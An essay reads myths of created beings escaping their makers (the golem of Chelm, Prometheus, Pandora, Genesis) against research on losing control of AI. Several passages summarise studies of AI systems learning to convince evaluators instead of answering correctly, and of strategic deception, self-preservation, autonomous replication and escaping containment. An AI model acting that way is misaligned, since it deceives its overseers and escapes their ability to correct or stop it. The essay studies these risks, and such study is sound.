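# Myths of creations that escape their makers, and their use in arguments about losing control of AI

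## What is the pattern, and what does losing control of AI mean?

People have long told stories about created beings that escape their makers' control. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) most often cite the Greek myth of Prometheus, the opening chapters of Genesis, and the Jewish legends of the golem, a clay man whom a rabbi brings to life with holy words. Since Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), some have used such stories to argue that people could lose control of the machines they build. Others object that stories are not evidence about machines, or that the old texts do not contain the plot modern readers find in them.

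In one golem legend, set in the Polish town of Chelm, a rabbi shapes a servant out of clay and brings it to life by writing the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. The servant does the housework and grows a little every day. Rubbing out the first letter would change "truth" to "dead" and turn the servant back into clay, but by the time the rabbi becomes frightened, he can no longer reach its forehead. So he orders the servant to bend down and pull off his boots, rubs out the letter, and dies under the clay that falls on him.

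Most tales of this kind have the same parts. A maker creates a being that can act without step-by-step direction, gives it some power (here, strength for housework) and sets it a limit (here, the letter that the rabbi can rub out). Then comes a slip, followed by a remedy that works or fails. In the Chelm story, the remedy arguably does both. The slip is easy to miss because the servant never misbehaves. The limit worked when the rabbi wrote the letter, but it stopped working on an otherwise ordinary day, when the servant grew so tall that the rabbi could no longer reach its forehead.

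### Five forms of escape

Escape is any way in which a made being's conduct stops answering to its maker's will. It needs no flight and no revolt. Five forms of it recur:

- Disobedience: the made being understands a command and breaks it. Adam and Eve eat from the tree that God has forbidden them.
- Literal obedience: the made being does what its maker said and not what its maker meant. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an enchanted broom carries water as ordered and keeps carrying it when the tub is full.
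- Runaway: growth or speed carries the made being past the point where anyone can stop it. The servant of Chelm comes close, since only a trick still works on it.
- Displacement: the made beings take over the place or power of their makers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave the world the word "robot", manufactured workers wipe out nearly all of humanity.
- Retaliation: the made being harms its maker in return for a wrong. Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature, and it kills the people he loves.

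A single story can contain several of these forms. Goethe's apprentice splits the broom with an axe to stop it, and then two brooms fetch water, so a case of literal obedience also becomes a runaway. Frankenstein's creature retaliates, but Victor destroys the mate he has begun to build for it because he fears displacement, since the pair might have offspring and the offspring might threaten the human race. The distinction between forms matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, a better-worded order would have prevented the apprentice's flood but would not have helped Victor.

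Broken tools, stolen weapons and grown children do not count as escaped creations, though they resemble them. An axe head that flies off its handle may kill the woodcutter, but the axe has only broken, since it cannot act and so cannot obey or disobey him. A stolen weapon works exactly as before, for someone else. A grown child is the closest case, since children do act for themselves and stop answering to their parents. But parents normally raise children to become independent, whereas the rabbi wanted a servant and continued to want one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since some makers in these stories behave much like parents.

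### The servant that obeys and ruins its master

A harder case is a servant that ruins its master by carrying out every order perfectly. Suppose a man has a servant that brings him wine whenever he calls for it, and he drinks himself to death. If he wanted each bottle when he called for it, the servant's conduct answered to his will throughout, so by the definition above it did not escape.

A small change to the case changes the verdict. Suppose the maker once ordered the servant to keep pouring no matter what he said later, and one night he wants it to stop but it pours on. The servant is obeying his order literally but not doing what he wants. The same is true if he asks never to be thirsty again and the servant drowns him. So "will" has to mean what the maker wants at the time, including whatever is too obvious for him to mention. It cannot mean what would be good for him, because then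 every harmful service would count as an escape, and the word would be useless.

Computer scientists face the same difficulty. Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control over an AI system in 2020, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) builds on his scheme. Under explicit control, the system follows direct orders. Under implicit control, it also applies common sense to them. Under intention-based control, it models what people want and does that. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy regards purely explicit control as unsafe because a system that takes its instructions literally can do harm by following them. Such control is also impossible in some cases, because no system can fully comply with the order "Disobey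 me".

The obvious cure is to give a system more room to interpret its orders, but a system that can reinterpret bad orders is less predictable, and Uuk and colleagues infer that nobody can fully control a system that has some autonomy. The drinker would probably live longer with a servant that refused him the fourth bottle, but that servant would not always obey him.

### What AI developers make

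The rabbi gives his clay life with a single word, and he knows which letter will take that life away. The developers of a modern AI system have no such letter, because they train the system instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes the process. A model, the program at the core of an AI system, is typically a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Developers feed it enormous numbers of examples (text, images, sound), and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths so that it does better. In a later stage, outputs that people prefer, or that a program can verify as correct, earn a reward, and the strengths are adjusted again to make such outputs more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour,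 and the report states that developers can neither fully predict nor fully control it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. To build one, developers start with a model, which on its own answers what someone sends it, and add software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. The agent plans, acts, and uses the results to plan its next action. Agents are therefore the AI systems that best fit the idea of a made being.

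Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. "Pursues" here describes the system's conduct and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Misalignment can arise when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. This problem, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification, resembles literal obedience. In one experiment they describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

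A system can also learn the wrong goal from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Little in the magic tales resembles this, because a sorcerer who words his order badly still knows which order the broom is following.

The rabbi is alone with his servant, while an AI system has developers, users and a wider public, and it can match the intentions of some and go against those of others. Another difference from the tales is that misalignment does not by itself mean that anyone has lost control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that developers might also keep an unaligned one under control with enough safeguards.

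### Two definitions of losing control

Researchers do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the definitions in use and found that some implicitly include failures that already occur, while others implicitly apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent systems.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". They treat such scenarios as hypothetical and distinguish them from the unintended behaviour of present systems. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The discussion concentrates on active loss of control, in which the systems themselves undermine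 oversight. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts this narrow definition because it singles out catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different level of urgency from other risks.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people instead of machines. Their complaint is that most of the literature discusses losing control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise on this account, since the sun rises whatever anyone does, and nobody can be in control of winning an honest lottery. A person, a company or a whole society needs four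 things to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose goals are sufficiently in line with the goals of the whole.

Control fails when any one of these four does, and none of the failures requires that control pass to anyone else. Chin and colleagues therefore claim that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of their examples, a court swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI can no longer do its work properly, though no machine has taken charge of it. In another, workers' skills decay because an AI system has been doing the work for them.

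This definition makes the man with the wine easier to classify. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels and hold that someone can keep control at one level while losing it at another. The drinker gets every bottle he asks for but loses his life, which he presumably also wanted to keep. He has lost control even though his servant has not escaped, because escape concerns what the made being does, while loss of control, in this sense, concerns what people are still able to do.

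The stories rank differently under the two definitions. By the standard of Bengio and colleagues, the broom is a minor case, because the old sorcerer comes home and stops it with a few words. The robots of *R.U.R.* easily meet the standard. Chelm is harder to classify, because the rabbi regains control and the harm is extreme, but only to him. Apollo Research offers a finer scale, on which a "deviation" is neither severe nor lasting, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and a "strict" one is both severe and lasting. Severity on this scale depends partly on how many people suffer, so the death of one rabbi would probably count as a deviation.

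Neither definition quite suits a comparison of tales with machines. The broad one includes harms that have no villain, but it also covers a truck that skids on a wet road and a parliament that deadlocks over one vote, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. It is therefore too wide to pick out what people fear about AI in particular. The narrow one does pick this out, but it leaves out nearly everything that might happen before the outcome it describes. A middle definition seems more useful, in which loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. This does not require a catastrophe, but the AI systems must be what people cannot steer, which excludes the swamped court.

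Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's side, as the inability to reliably predict or steer a system. To assess the evidence that AI systems could bring this about, they rated 19 recent studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial test settings, rather than a probability. The verdict is also based on systems available up to mid-2025, which are at least a generation behind the current ones, so it is a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

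People have brought old stories into the debate about losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues trace the concern back to Wiener and two other founders of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he suggested that machines would one day take control. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the machines in the novel never do. This raises two questions about any tale of a made being that escapes: what happens in the text itself, rather than in a summary, and whether any of it applies to AI, since golems were not trained as AI systems are.

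## Is Prometheus a story about a creation that escapes?

No creation turns on its maker in the main ancient versions of the Prometheus myth. Prometheus is a Titan, one of a family of gods that fought Zeus, the king of the gods, for power. He steals fire and gives it to humans, and Zeus punishes him. Zeus loses control of another god, whom he did not make. The versions differ on where humans came from and whether fire did them any good, and the modern disagreement over the myth stems largely from these differences.

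### Hesiod's two versions

The oldest accounts come from the poet Hesiod, who wrote about 2,700 years ago. In his *Theogony*, a poem on the births and wars of the gods, gods and men are dividing an ox. Prometheus hides the good meat under the animal's stomach, wraps the bones in shining fat, and asks Zeus to choose. Zeus sees through the trick but takes the bones anyway, and in his anger he denies men fire. Prometheus then steals it for them in a hollow fennel stalk.

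In revenge, Zeus chains Prometheus up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. To punish men as well, he has Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, mould a young woman out of earth as "the price of fire". Hesiod says all women descend from her and compares them to drones living off the work of bees.

Hesiod tells the story again in *Works and Days*, with much more about the woman, who is now named Pandora. *Myths of the Greek and Roman Gods*, a textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University, recommends reading the two accounts together because each has details that the other lacks. In *Works and Days*, Hephaestus mixes earth with water and gives Pandora a human voice and strength. Athena teaches her to weave, Aphrodite makes her desirable, and Hermes gives her a deceitful nature on Zeus's orders. Zeus then sends her as a gift to Epimetheus, the brother of Prometheus.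 Prometheus had warned him never to accept a gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus takes her in and understands what he has accepted only afterwards. Pandora lifts the lid off a great jar, and sickness and trouble spread over the earth while only Hope stays inside.

Pandora is a made being, but she never escapes. Her maker ordered that she be deceitful. Hesiod doesn't say that she opens the jar out of curiosity or against instructions, as she does in many modern retellings, and in his version even Hope stays in the jar because Zeus wants it there. She therefore fits none of the five forms of escape. Epimetheus does lose control of what happens in his house, but he received Pandora rather than making her. Her story would work better as a warning about AI built to harm others than about AI that escapes its developers' control.

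A clearer case of disobedience comes a few lines later in the same poem, and Prometheus has no part in it. Hesiod says the gods made a golden race of mortals and then a much worse silver one, who could not keep from doing wrong. Zeus did away with the silver race because they would not honour the gods. They disobeyed their makers, but Zeus had no trouble getting rid of them.

In both his tellings of the Prometheus story, Hesiod draws the moral that nobody can escape the will of Zeus. He points out in the *Theogony* that Prometheus was cleverer than anyone and still ended up in chains.

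### What humans receive in later versions

The audience's sympathies shift in *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus (here in a 1926 translation), though most modern scholars think an unknown playwright wrote it. The play opens with Hephaestus nailing Prometheus to a cliff. Zeus had just won power with the help of Prometheus's advice, and he meant to destroy the human race and create another. Prometheus alone opposed the plan. He gave humans "blind hopes" so that they would stop foreseeing their doom, and then he gave them fire.

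He also gives them nearly all their other skills. He says that before he came, people lived like ants in sunless caves and did everything without judgement. He taught them to build houses, tell the seasons by the stars, count, write, mix medicines and read omens. He harnessed animals for them, invented ships and revealed the metals under the ground.

Prometheus does not claim to have made the humans he saves. If they are Zeus's creatures, then Zeus is a maker who wants to scrap his work and start again, and his creatures survive against his will. But they survive because another god steps in, and they do nothing to Zeus. The chorus of sea nymphs asks Prometheus what help he could expect from "creatures of a day". No one in the play worries that humans with fire might threaten the gods.

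The threat to Zeus is a child he might father. Prometheus knows that Zeus is planning a marriage that would produce a son mightier than his father, and he refuses to name the bride until Zeus frees him. Zeus has chained him to a rock but cannot make him talk. The son is a possible case of displacement, but he has nothing to do with fire or humans.

The play also has one moment of disgust with technology, when Hephaestus, who pities Prometheus, curses his own handicraft as he hammers the chains into place. Power, the enforcer Zeus has sent to supervise him, replies that the craft is in no way to blame. They are arguing about the chains, which do exactly what Hephaestus made them to do.

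Plato's *Protagoras* (in a 1924 translation) presents a different danger. Protagoras, a professional teacher, tells the myth to explain why Athenians let any citizen advise on public affairs. In his version, the gods mould all mortal creatures out of earth and fire and leave Prometheus and Epimetheus to equip them. Epimetheus gives all the fur, hooves and claws to the animals and has nothing left for humans. Prometheus finds them naked and unarmed, so he steals fire and the practical arts from the workshop that Hephaestus and Athena share. He cannot steal the art of living together, because Zeus keeps it in a citadel with terrible guards.

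Humans now have clothes, houses and speech but no cities. Wild beasts kill people who live apart, and when people band together for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus fears they will die out and sends Hermes to give them respect and right. Hermes asks whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one doctor can treat many. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because cities cannot exist otherwise, and adds a law that anyone incapable of sharing in them must die.

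Of all the ancient versions, this one works best as a warning about technology, because people get powerful skills before they can be trusted with one another. But the humans endanger each other, not the gods. They are the only animals that worship the gods, and Zeus, who tortures Prometheus in the other versions, rescues them in this one.

Later writers, including Ovid and Apollodorus, have Prometheus himself mould the first humans from clay. Michael Falk, in *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries* (2025), concludes that the Greeks thought of humans as a form of artificial intelligence. He relies on *Gods and Robots* (2018) by the historian Adrienne Mayor, who shows that the ancients often depicted Prometheus as a craftsman making people with ordinary tools in an ordinary workshop. The tools are good evidence that the Greeks could imagine making a person as skilled work,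 and not only as a miracle, but weaker evidence that anyone expected a human craftsman to be able to do it.

Falk also argues that Hephaestus made Pandora with the same fire that Prometheus gave to humans, which would seem to imply that humans can use it to make intelligent beings of their own. Hesiod gives little support for this. His Hephaestus makes her from earth and water, and neither poem mentions a forge. Even in versions where Prometheus makes human beings, they never turn against him. Zeus punishes him for what he gave them.

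### Greek stories closer to the pattern

The Greek gods most feared losing power to their own children. Hesiod tells how Cronos learned that one of his sons would overthrow him, so he swallowed each child at birth. His wife Rhea saved Zeus, the youngest, by handing Cronos a stone wrapped in baby clothes. Zeus grew up and took his father's throne.

Zeus then hears a similar warning about his first wife, Metis, the wisest of gods and mortals. She is destined to bear Athena, equal to her father in strength and understanding, and then a son who will be king of gods and men. Zeus tricks Metis and swallows her while she is pregnant with Athena, so the son is never born. Athena is later born from Zeus's head, and Metis goes on advising him from inside his belly.

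Grown children do not normally count as creations that escape, but Cronos and Zeus want to rule for ever, and in that respect they are more like the rabbi of Chelm than like ordinary parents. Cronos therefore suffers something close to displacement, although nobody designed Zeus. In the case of Metis, Zeus prevents his own displacement by acting before his rival exists, whereas Cronos was too late once he had a son hidden from him on Crete.

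The most literal escape is in Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation). Socrates says that the moving statues made by Daedalus, the legendary inventor, run away unless someone ties them down. He compares an untied statue to a runaway slave, worth little to its owner, but says a tied one is very valuable because it is so finely made. Disobedience is the closest of the five forms, but it doesn't fit exactly, because nobody orders the statues to stay and they do no harm by leaving.

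Socrates also discusses the statues without fear. He uses them to represent true opinions, which are useful while they last but slip out of the mind unless a person ties them down by working out the reasons for them. According to a note to the translation, he only pretends to believe the legend. The passage shows that Greeks could easily imagine an artificial thing leaving its owner, and that at least one of them could joke about it.

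Talos is a bronze giant who guards Crete in the epic of the Argonauts, the heroes who sail with Jason. He walks round the island three times a day, and when the Argonauts try to land, he breaks rocks off the cliff to keep them away. His one weak spot is a vein at the ankle, under a thin layer of skin. Medea conquers him with her magic, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. In the epic he is the last of an old race of bronze men, while in other accounts Hephaestus makes him.

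Talos does not escape in either account. He does his job until an enemy destroys him, and some scholars take his side for that reason. His story belongs with the broken tools, except that someone breaks him on purpose. If the story offers a lesson about machines, it is that sabotage can defeat even a completely loyal guard once an outsider finds its weak point.

The golden attendants of Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad* have minds and voices. They help their lame master walk, and they never fail or rebel. This example counts against any claim that the Greeks thought an artificial mind was bound to turn on its maker.

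### What the modern readings can claim

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says the Prometheus myth expresses the fear that "technology of our own creation will rise up and destroy us". In his summary, Prometheus brought people the destructive power of fire, and the gods condemned him to perpetual torture for it. Andreessen uses the myth to suggest that the fear of AI is an inherited reflex. In a manifesto that his firm, a16z, published later that year, he wrote that the myth "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as *Frankenstein* and *Terminator*. Fortune (2023), reporting on the manifesto, called the myth a cautionary tale.

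The ancient texts support very little of this. Humans do not create the fire, and it never rises up against anyone. Zeus punishes Prometheus for stealing it and defying him, and never objects that fire is dangerous to use. In Hesiod, the torture eventually ends when Zeus allows Heracles to kill the eagle. Andreessen also complains that "this mythology" ignores the far greater benefits of new technology, but in *Prometheus Bound* the hero spends about seventy lines listing them.

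Andreessen is probably reading the myth through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which he mentions in his next sentence and whose subtitle is *The Modern Prometheus*. His case would be stronger if he relied on Hesiod alone. In *Works and Days*, men live free of disease and hard labour until Pandora arrives, and Zeus warns Prometheus that the stolen fire will be a plague to him and to future generations. Hesiod clearly thought that humans had suffered greatly for gaining fire. But Zeus sends the harm himself, out of anger, and if he had ignored the theft, people would have had fire without the plagues.

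In PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale*, Virginia Postrel answers Andreessen that Prometheus is a benefactor who knowingly sacrifices himself for humanity. She reads his punishment as showing the tyranny of Zeus, not the dangers of fire, and the myth as expressing gratitude for *technē*, the Greek word for skill or craft. The long list of gifts she quotes from *Prometheus Bound* supports her reading well. In the same play, Prometheus admits that he did wrong "of my own will" but does not regret helping people.

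Her reading fits Hesiod much less well. Zeus's plan to wipe out humanity, which she treats as part of the myth in general, comes from the play. Her detail that the replacement species would be "subordinate" is in neither text. In Hesiod, Prometheus is partly to blame for the loss of the fire he later steals, because his trick with the ox made Zeus withhold it. Hesiod does tell the story as a warning, but the warning is against trying to outwit Zeus.

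Even in the play, one character treats Prometheus's fate as a cautionary tale. Oceanus, a fellow god, advises him to submit and offers to plead with Zeus, but then decides against it. "Your plight, Prometheus, is my instructor", he says as he prepares to go home. He has learned to keep quiet under a new and violent ruler.

Postrel is right to disagree with Andreessen on the main point, because no ancient version is about a technology that gets out of control. But she goes too far in giving the myth a single meaning. Her view of Zeus as simply a tyrant is also less certain than it seems, because it depends on a play whose sequels are lost. In the surviving play, Prometheus predicts that Zeus will one day calm down and become his friend. If the sequels showed that happening, the Greek audience may have thought better of Zeus than Postrel does.

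## How does Genesis treat creatures that disobey their maker?

In the opening chapters of Genesis, creatures disobey their maker, which none does in the main versions of the Prometheus myth. God forbids the first humans to eat from one tree, and they eat from it. Later he regrets having made people and drowns nearly all of them. When the survivors' descendants start building a great tower, he confuses their speech and the work stops. His reason for acting and his remedy differ each time. The humans never endanger him, though, and many Jewish and Christian readers have held that he wanted creatures capable of disobeying him.

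In Genesis, God gives humans their power, whereas in the Greek myth they have fire because Prometheus stole it for them. God makes them "in our image", gives them dominion over the fish, the birds and every other animal, and tells them to multiply, fill the earth and subdue it. He has not yet forbidden them anything when he looks over everything he has made and finds it "very good", in the English of The Holy See's *The Book of Genesis*.

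### Eden

The prohibition comes in the second chapter, which gives a second, different account of the creation of humans. God shapes a man from dust, breathes life into him and puts him in a garden to look after it. The man may eat from every tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, "for in the day that you eat of it you shall die". God gives this order before the woman exists. When the serpent asks her about it, she says that they may not even touch the tree, which God never said. Perhaps the man passed the order on badly, but the narrator doesn't explain. She clearly knows that she must not eat, so she disobeys knowingly when she does.

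The serpent is one of the wild animals God made, so it is among those he told humans to rule. It tells the woman that if she eats the forbidden fruit she will not die, but her eyes will open and she will be like God, knowing good and evil. She sees that the fruit is good to eat, beautiful, and a source of wisdom. She shows no wish to harm God or take his place. She eats it, then her husband does, and they notice for the first time that they are naked.

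Most of what the serpent tells Eve about the forbidden fruit turns out to be true. God confirms that the man "has become like one of us, knowing good and evil", and Adam lives to be 930. He eventually dies, but only after God has cut him off from the tree of life.

Before that, God questions the humans. The man blames "the woman whom you gave to be with me", which comes close to blaming God. The woman blames the serpent. God condemns the serpent to crawl, the woman to painful childbirth and her husband's rule, and the man to hard labour on poor soil. God then makes clothes for the man and the woman.

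The expulsion from the garden is a separate measure, taken because the man might "take also from the tree of life, and eat, and live forever". Before he has reached for the fruit, God sends the humans away and sets cherubim, heavenly guardians, and a flaming sword to block the path to the tree. Translators differ over how to read God's words. According to TIPs' *Translation commentary on Genesis 3:22*, some make God say that the man must not be allowed to do this, while others have him voice an unwelcome possibility. The Jewish translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, takes the second approach, using "what if".

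God at first forbids the man only the tree of knowledge, and bars him from the tree of life once he has eaten from it. God apparently objects to one creature having both knowledge and eternal life, but he does not say why, or whom such a creature would harm. His remark that the man has become "like one of us" sounds like a worry about rank, which would bring the story close to myths in which creatures displace their makers. But a reader could also see the ban as mercy, because God has just sentenced the man to a life of hard labor that would never end if he could not die.

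God responds by cutting off the humans' access to the tree of life, and nobody in the story gets back to it. The humans keep the knowledge they gained by disobeying.

### The flood and a Babylonian parallel

By the tenth generation humans have multiplied, as God told them to, and the earth is full of violence. God sees that "every inclination of the thoughts of their hearts was only evil continually". The fault this time is in their character rather than in breaking a particular order. God is sorry that he made them, and the narrator describes him as grieving rather than afraid. He decides to wipe them out along with the animals.

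God responds by destroying his creation in a flood and starting again with a few survivors. He picks Noah, the one righteous man of his time, who "did all that God commanded him", and saves him with his family and animals of every kind to breed. If the aim was to produce better humans, it failed, and God acknowledges this as soon as the water has gone down. He promises never again to destroy every living creature, "for the inclination of the human heart is evil from youth", which is almost the same observation that made him send the flood. Noah soon gets drunk on his own wine, and when he wakes he condemns his grandson's descendants to slavery.

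After the flood, God lets humans eat meat but not blood, and makes them responsible for punishing murder. He also promises never to destroy the earth by flood again, with the rainbow to remind him of his promise. He voluntarily gives up his most powerful remedy, even though humans are still inclined to evil.

The Babylonian poem *Atrahasis*, from about the seventeenth century BC, has a similar flood, but a very different conflict leads to it. The lesser gods, who dig canals for the greater ones, go on strike. To replace them, the gods make humans out of clay and the flesh and blood of a slaughtered god. The humans multiply, and their noise keeps Enlil, one of the chief gods, awake. He sends disease, then famine, and finally a flood, which Atrahasis survives in a boat because another god has warned him. With almost everyone dead, the gods have nobody left to feed them with offerings. They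 let humanity continue but make some women barren and let some infants die, to keep the numbers down.

The humans in *Atrahasis* do their work and disobey no one. Enlil objects to their noise, a side effect of their numbers, so the story is closer to one about a runaway process than one about disobedience. The God of Genesis doesn't object to human numbers, and after the flood he repeats the command to multiply. He puts the first man to work in a garden but doesn't depend on the work, whereas the Babylonian gods go hungry when they destroy their workers. In that respect they are more like a company that relies on its AI systems and might therefore hesitate to switch them off.

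### Babel

After the flood everyone speaks one language. A group settles on a plain, learns to bake bricks, and decides to build a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens". They want to make a name for themselves, and they are afraid of being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look. He says that they are one people with one language, that "this is only the beginning of what they will do", and that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them. So he confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building.

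It is hard to say what the builders of Babel did wrong. No one had forbidden them to build a tower. God had twice told humans to fill the earth, so they may have been resisting him by trying to stay in one place, but he doesn't accuse them of it. He talks instead about what they might do next. Of the Genesis episodes, this one is the most relevant to runaway AI, because God sees a growing ability and halts it early.

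God's remedy at Babel is to limit cooperation. This is much gentler than the flood, since nobody dies and the builders presumably keep their skills, though they can't combine their work. It also takes God no effort, so it is difficult to believe that the tower ever threatened him, even though he sounds alarmed.

### Did God want creatures that could disobey?

If God knows everything, he knew about the fruit and the violence in advance, so it is odd that he regretted anything. In Genesis Rabbah, a collection of Jewish interpretations whose editing Sefaria dates to the fourth or fifth century, a heretic raises this problem with Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korcha. The rabbi asks the man whether he has ever had a son, and what he did when the boy was born. The man says he celebrated. The rabbi asks whether he didn't know that his son would die one day, and the man replies that there is a time for joy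 and a time for mourning. The rabbi says it was the same for God.

On this account, God grieved over the flood but was not surprised by it. The medieval commentator Rashi ends his version of the exchange by explaining that God knew people would sin and perish, but made them for the sake of the righteous who would descend from them.

Another passage of Genesis Rabbah, in Posen Library's *Genesis Rabbah on Theodicy*, sets the argument before Adam existed. The Steinsaltz Center explains that the rabbis took the plural in God's words "Let us make humankind" to mean that he deliberated over whether to make humans at all. The angels split into parties. Lovingkindness is in favour because humans will be kind, and Righteousness agrees. Truth is against because they will be full of lies, and Peace because they will never stop quarrelling. God throws Truth to the ground. In Rabbi Huna's account, God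 makes Adam while the angels are still debating and tells them that there is no use arguing now.

God does not refute Truth or Peace, and the rest of Genesis supports them both. He seems to have decided that humans were worth having anyway. A third passage suggests why he couldn't have left out the evil impulse. In it, a rabbi argues that God included this impulse when he called his work "very good", because without it nobody would build a house, marry or have children. If that is right, a maker who removed the impulse that gets people into trouble would have a harmless creature that did very little.

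Christian writers put more weight on freedom. Augustine points out in *City of God* (early fifth century) how little God had asked of Adam, who only had to leave one tree alone in a garden full of food, while Abraham was told to kill his son. Augustine says God gave this "very brief and very light precept" to remind a creature "whose service was to be free" that it had a lord. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), God similarly says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and asks what humans' loyalty would have proved if they had been unable to disobey.

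This defence explains why God would leave humans able to disobey, but it is less good at explaining why they did. Augustine makes the difficulty worse by insisting that the order was very easy to obey, which leaves it unclear why well-made people with plenty to eat would break it. An all-powerful maker could perhaps have created people who were free to take the fruit but never wanted to. The usual answer is that wants arranged in that way would not really be the creature's own. But humans did not choose their original wants in Eden either, so anyone who gives this answer must explain why some ways of being made leave a person free and others don't.

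Jewish commentators took the point about freedom further than Milton did. Etzion's *And the Lord regretted*, a lesson from an Israeli religious seminary, collects several of their views. Maimonides held that God's knowledge is so unlike ours that people can't understand how it fits with free choice. His critic the Raavad thought this was no answer, and compared God to an astrologer, who foresees what a person will do without making him do it. Chaim ibn Attar, known as the Or Ha-Chaim, proposed that God can choose not to know, and that he shuts some future events out of his mind so that the wicked cannot claim his knowledge forced them.

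The Or Ha-Chaim also explains the serpent, saying that the harder a temptation is to resist, the greater the reward for resisting it. He cites a parable about a king who hires a prostitute to test his son's obedience. The lesson's author finds this beautiful in theory but almost unimaginable in practice, and asks whether any of us would test our own children like that. The tree is just as hard to explain, since no one planning a home garden would plant something deadly in it and then warn the family. The Or Ha-Chaim answers that God forbade the tree to keep knowledge of evil out of the human mind. God therefore made choice possible but advised the humans to stay well away from it, which looks more like a compromise than a plan to test them.

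Augustine reads the story of Adam and Eve as one about creatures losing control of themselves, though it looks like one about a maker losing control of his creatures. He says that their punishment for disobeying God was that their own minds and bodies stopped obeying them. People grow old, fall ill and feel desires they do not want, and they cannot prevent any of this by willing it. God suffers nothing from their disobedience, since he never needed their service.

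### Using Genesis to think about AI

Roman Yampolskiy, whose types of control over AI came up earlier, had already turned to theology in 2016. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, called God "the original designer of biological robots" and said that he had faced a control problem much like ours. (The co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) They claim that theologians have been analysing most proposals for safe AI for millennia, and in support they list eight pairs:

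| Religion | AI |
|---|---|
| The Ten Commandments | Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics |
| The second coming | The singularity, when machines overtake people |
| Physical worlds | The "AI box", a sealed environment for an AI system |
| Free will | An algorithm that can behave differently on the same input |
| Angels | Friendly AI |
| Religion | Machine ethics |
| The purpose of life | Terminal goals, which a system pursues for their own sake |
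| Souls | Uploads, or digital copies of minds |

None of these comparisons comes with an argument or refers to an episode in Genesis, and some are weak. An algorithm that flips a coin is unpredictable, but a coin cannot understand an order and decide to break it, as Eve did. Angels are poor models of friendly AI because Christian tradition counts Satan among them.

A rabbinic dispute about Genesis supports the comparison with the AI box. In a passage of Genesis Rabbah on Sefaria, Rabbi Yehudah says God regretted making humans on earth, because they would not have rebelled if he had made them in the upper world. Rabbi Nehemiah says God took comfort from the same decision, because humans would have corrupted the upper world too. They disagree about whether confinement provokes rebellion or limits the damage from it, which people who design boxes for AI systems also need to know.

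Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make a more serious argument earlier on, about what they call the Safe Human Problem. They argue that an AI system as intelligent as a person should be at least as hard to make safe as a person, and law, education, punishment and religion have all failed to produce a completely reliable human. As long as people have choices, they can take bribes, deceive, and put their own interests before those of the people they serve. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker therefore treat free will as a security flaw, whereas Augustine and Milton think it gives obedience its value. Genesis can't settle this, because it depends on what the maker wants. A parent may well prefer a child who is free to go wrong, but a hospital buying a system to check prescriptions has no such preference.

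They also point out that some people raised from early childhood to serve God give up their faith as adults, and suggest that a superintelligent machine might likewise reason its way out of being friendly to us. This shows that an intelligent being can drop a goal that others instilled in it. But many believers keep their faith, and others find it late in life, so the example is little help in predicting what a machine would do.

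The analogy is weakest when it compares God with AI developers. An all-knowing God who permits the fall has decided to accept it, while developers cannot fully foresee what their systems will do. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a company that releases a system knowing that earlier ones misbehaved also expects trouble and goes ahead, in some ways like the father in Rabbi Yehoshua's answer. But if the company gave Rashi's reason for going ahead, it would have to explain itself to the people who would bear the harm.

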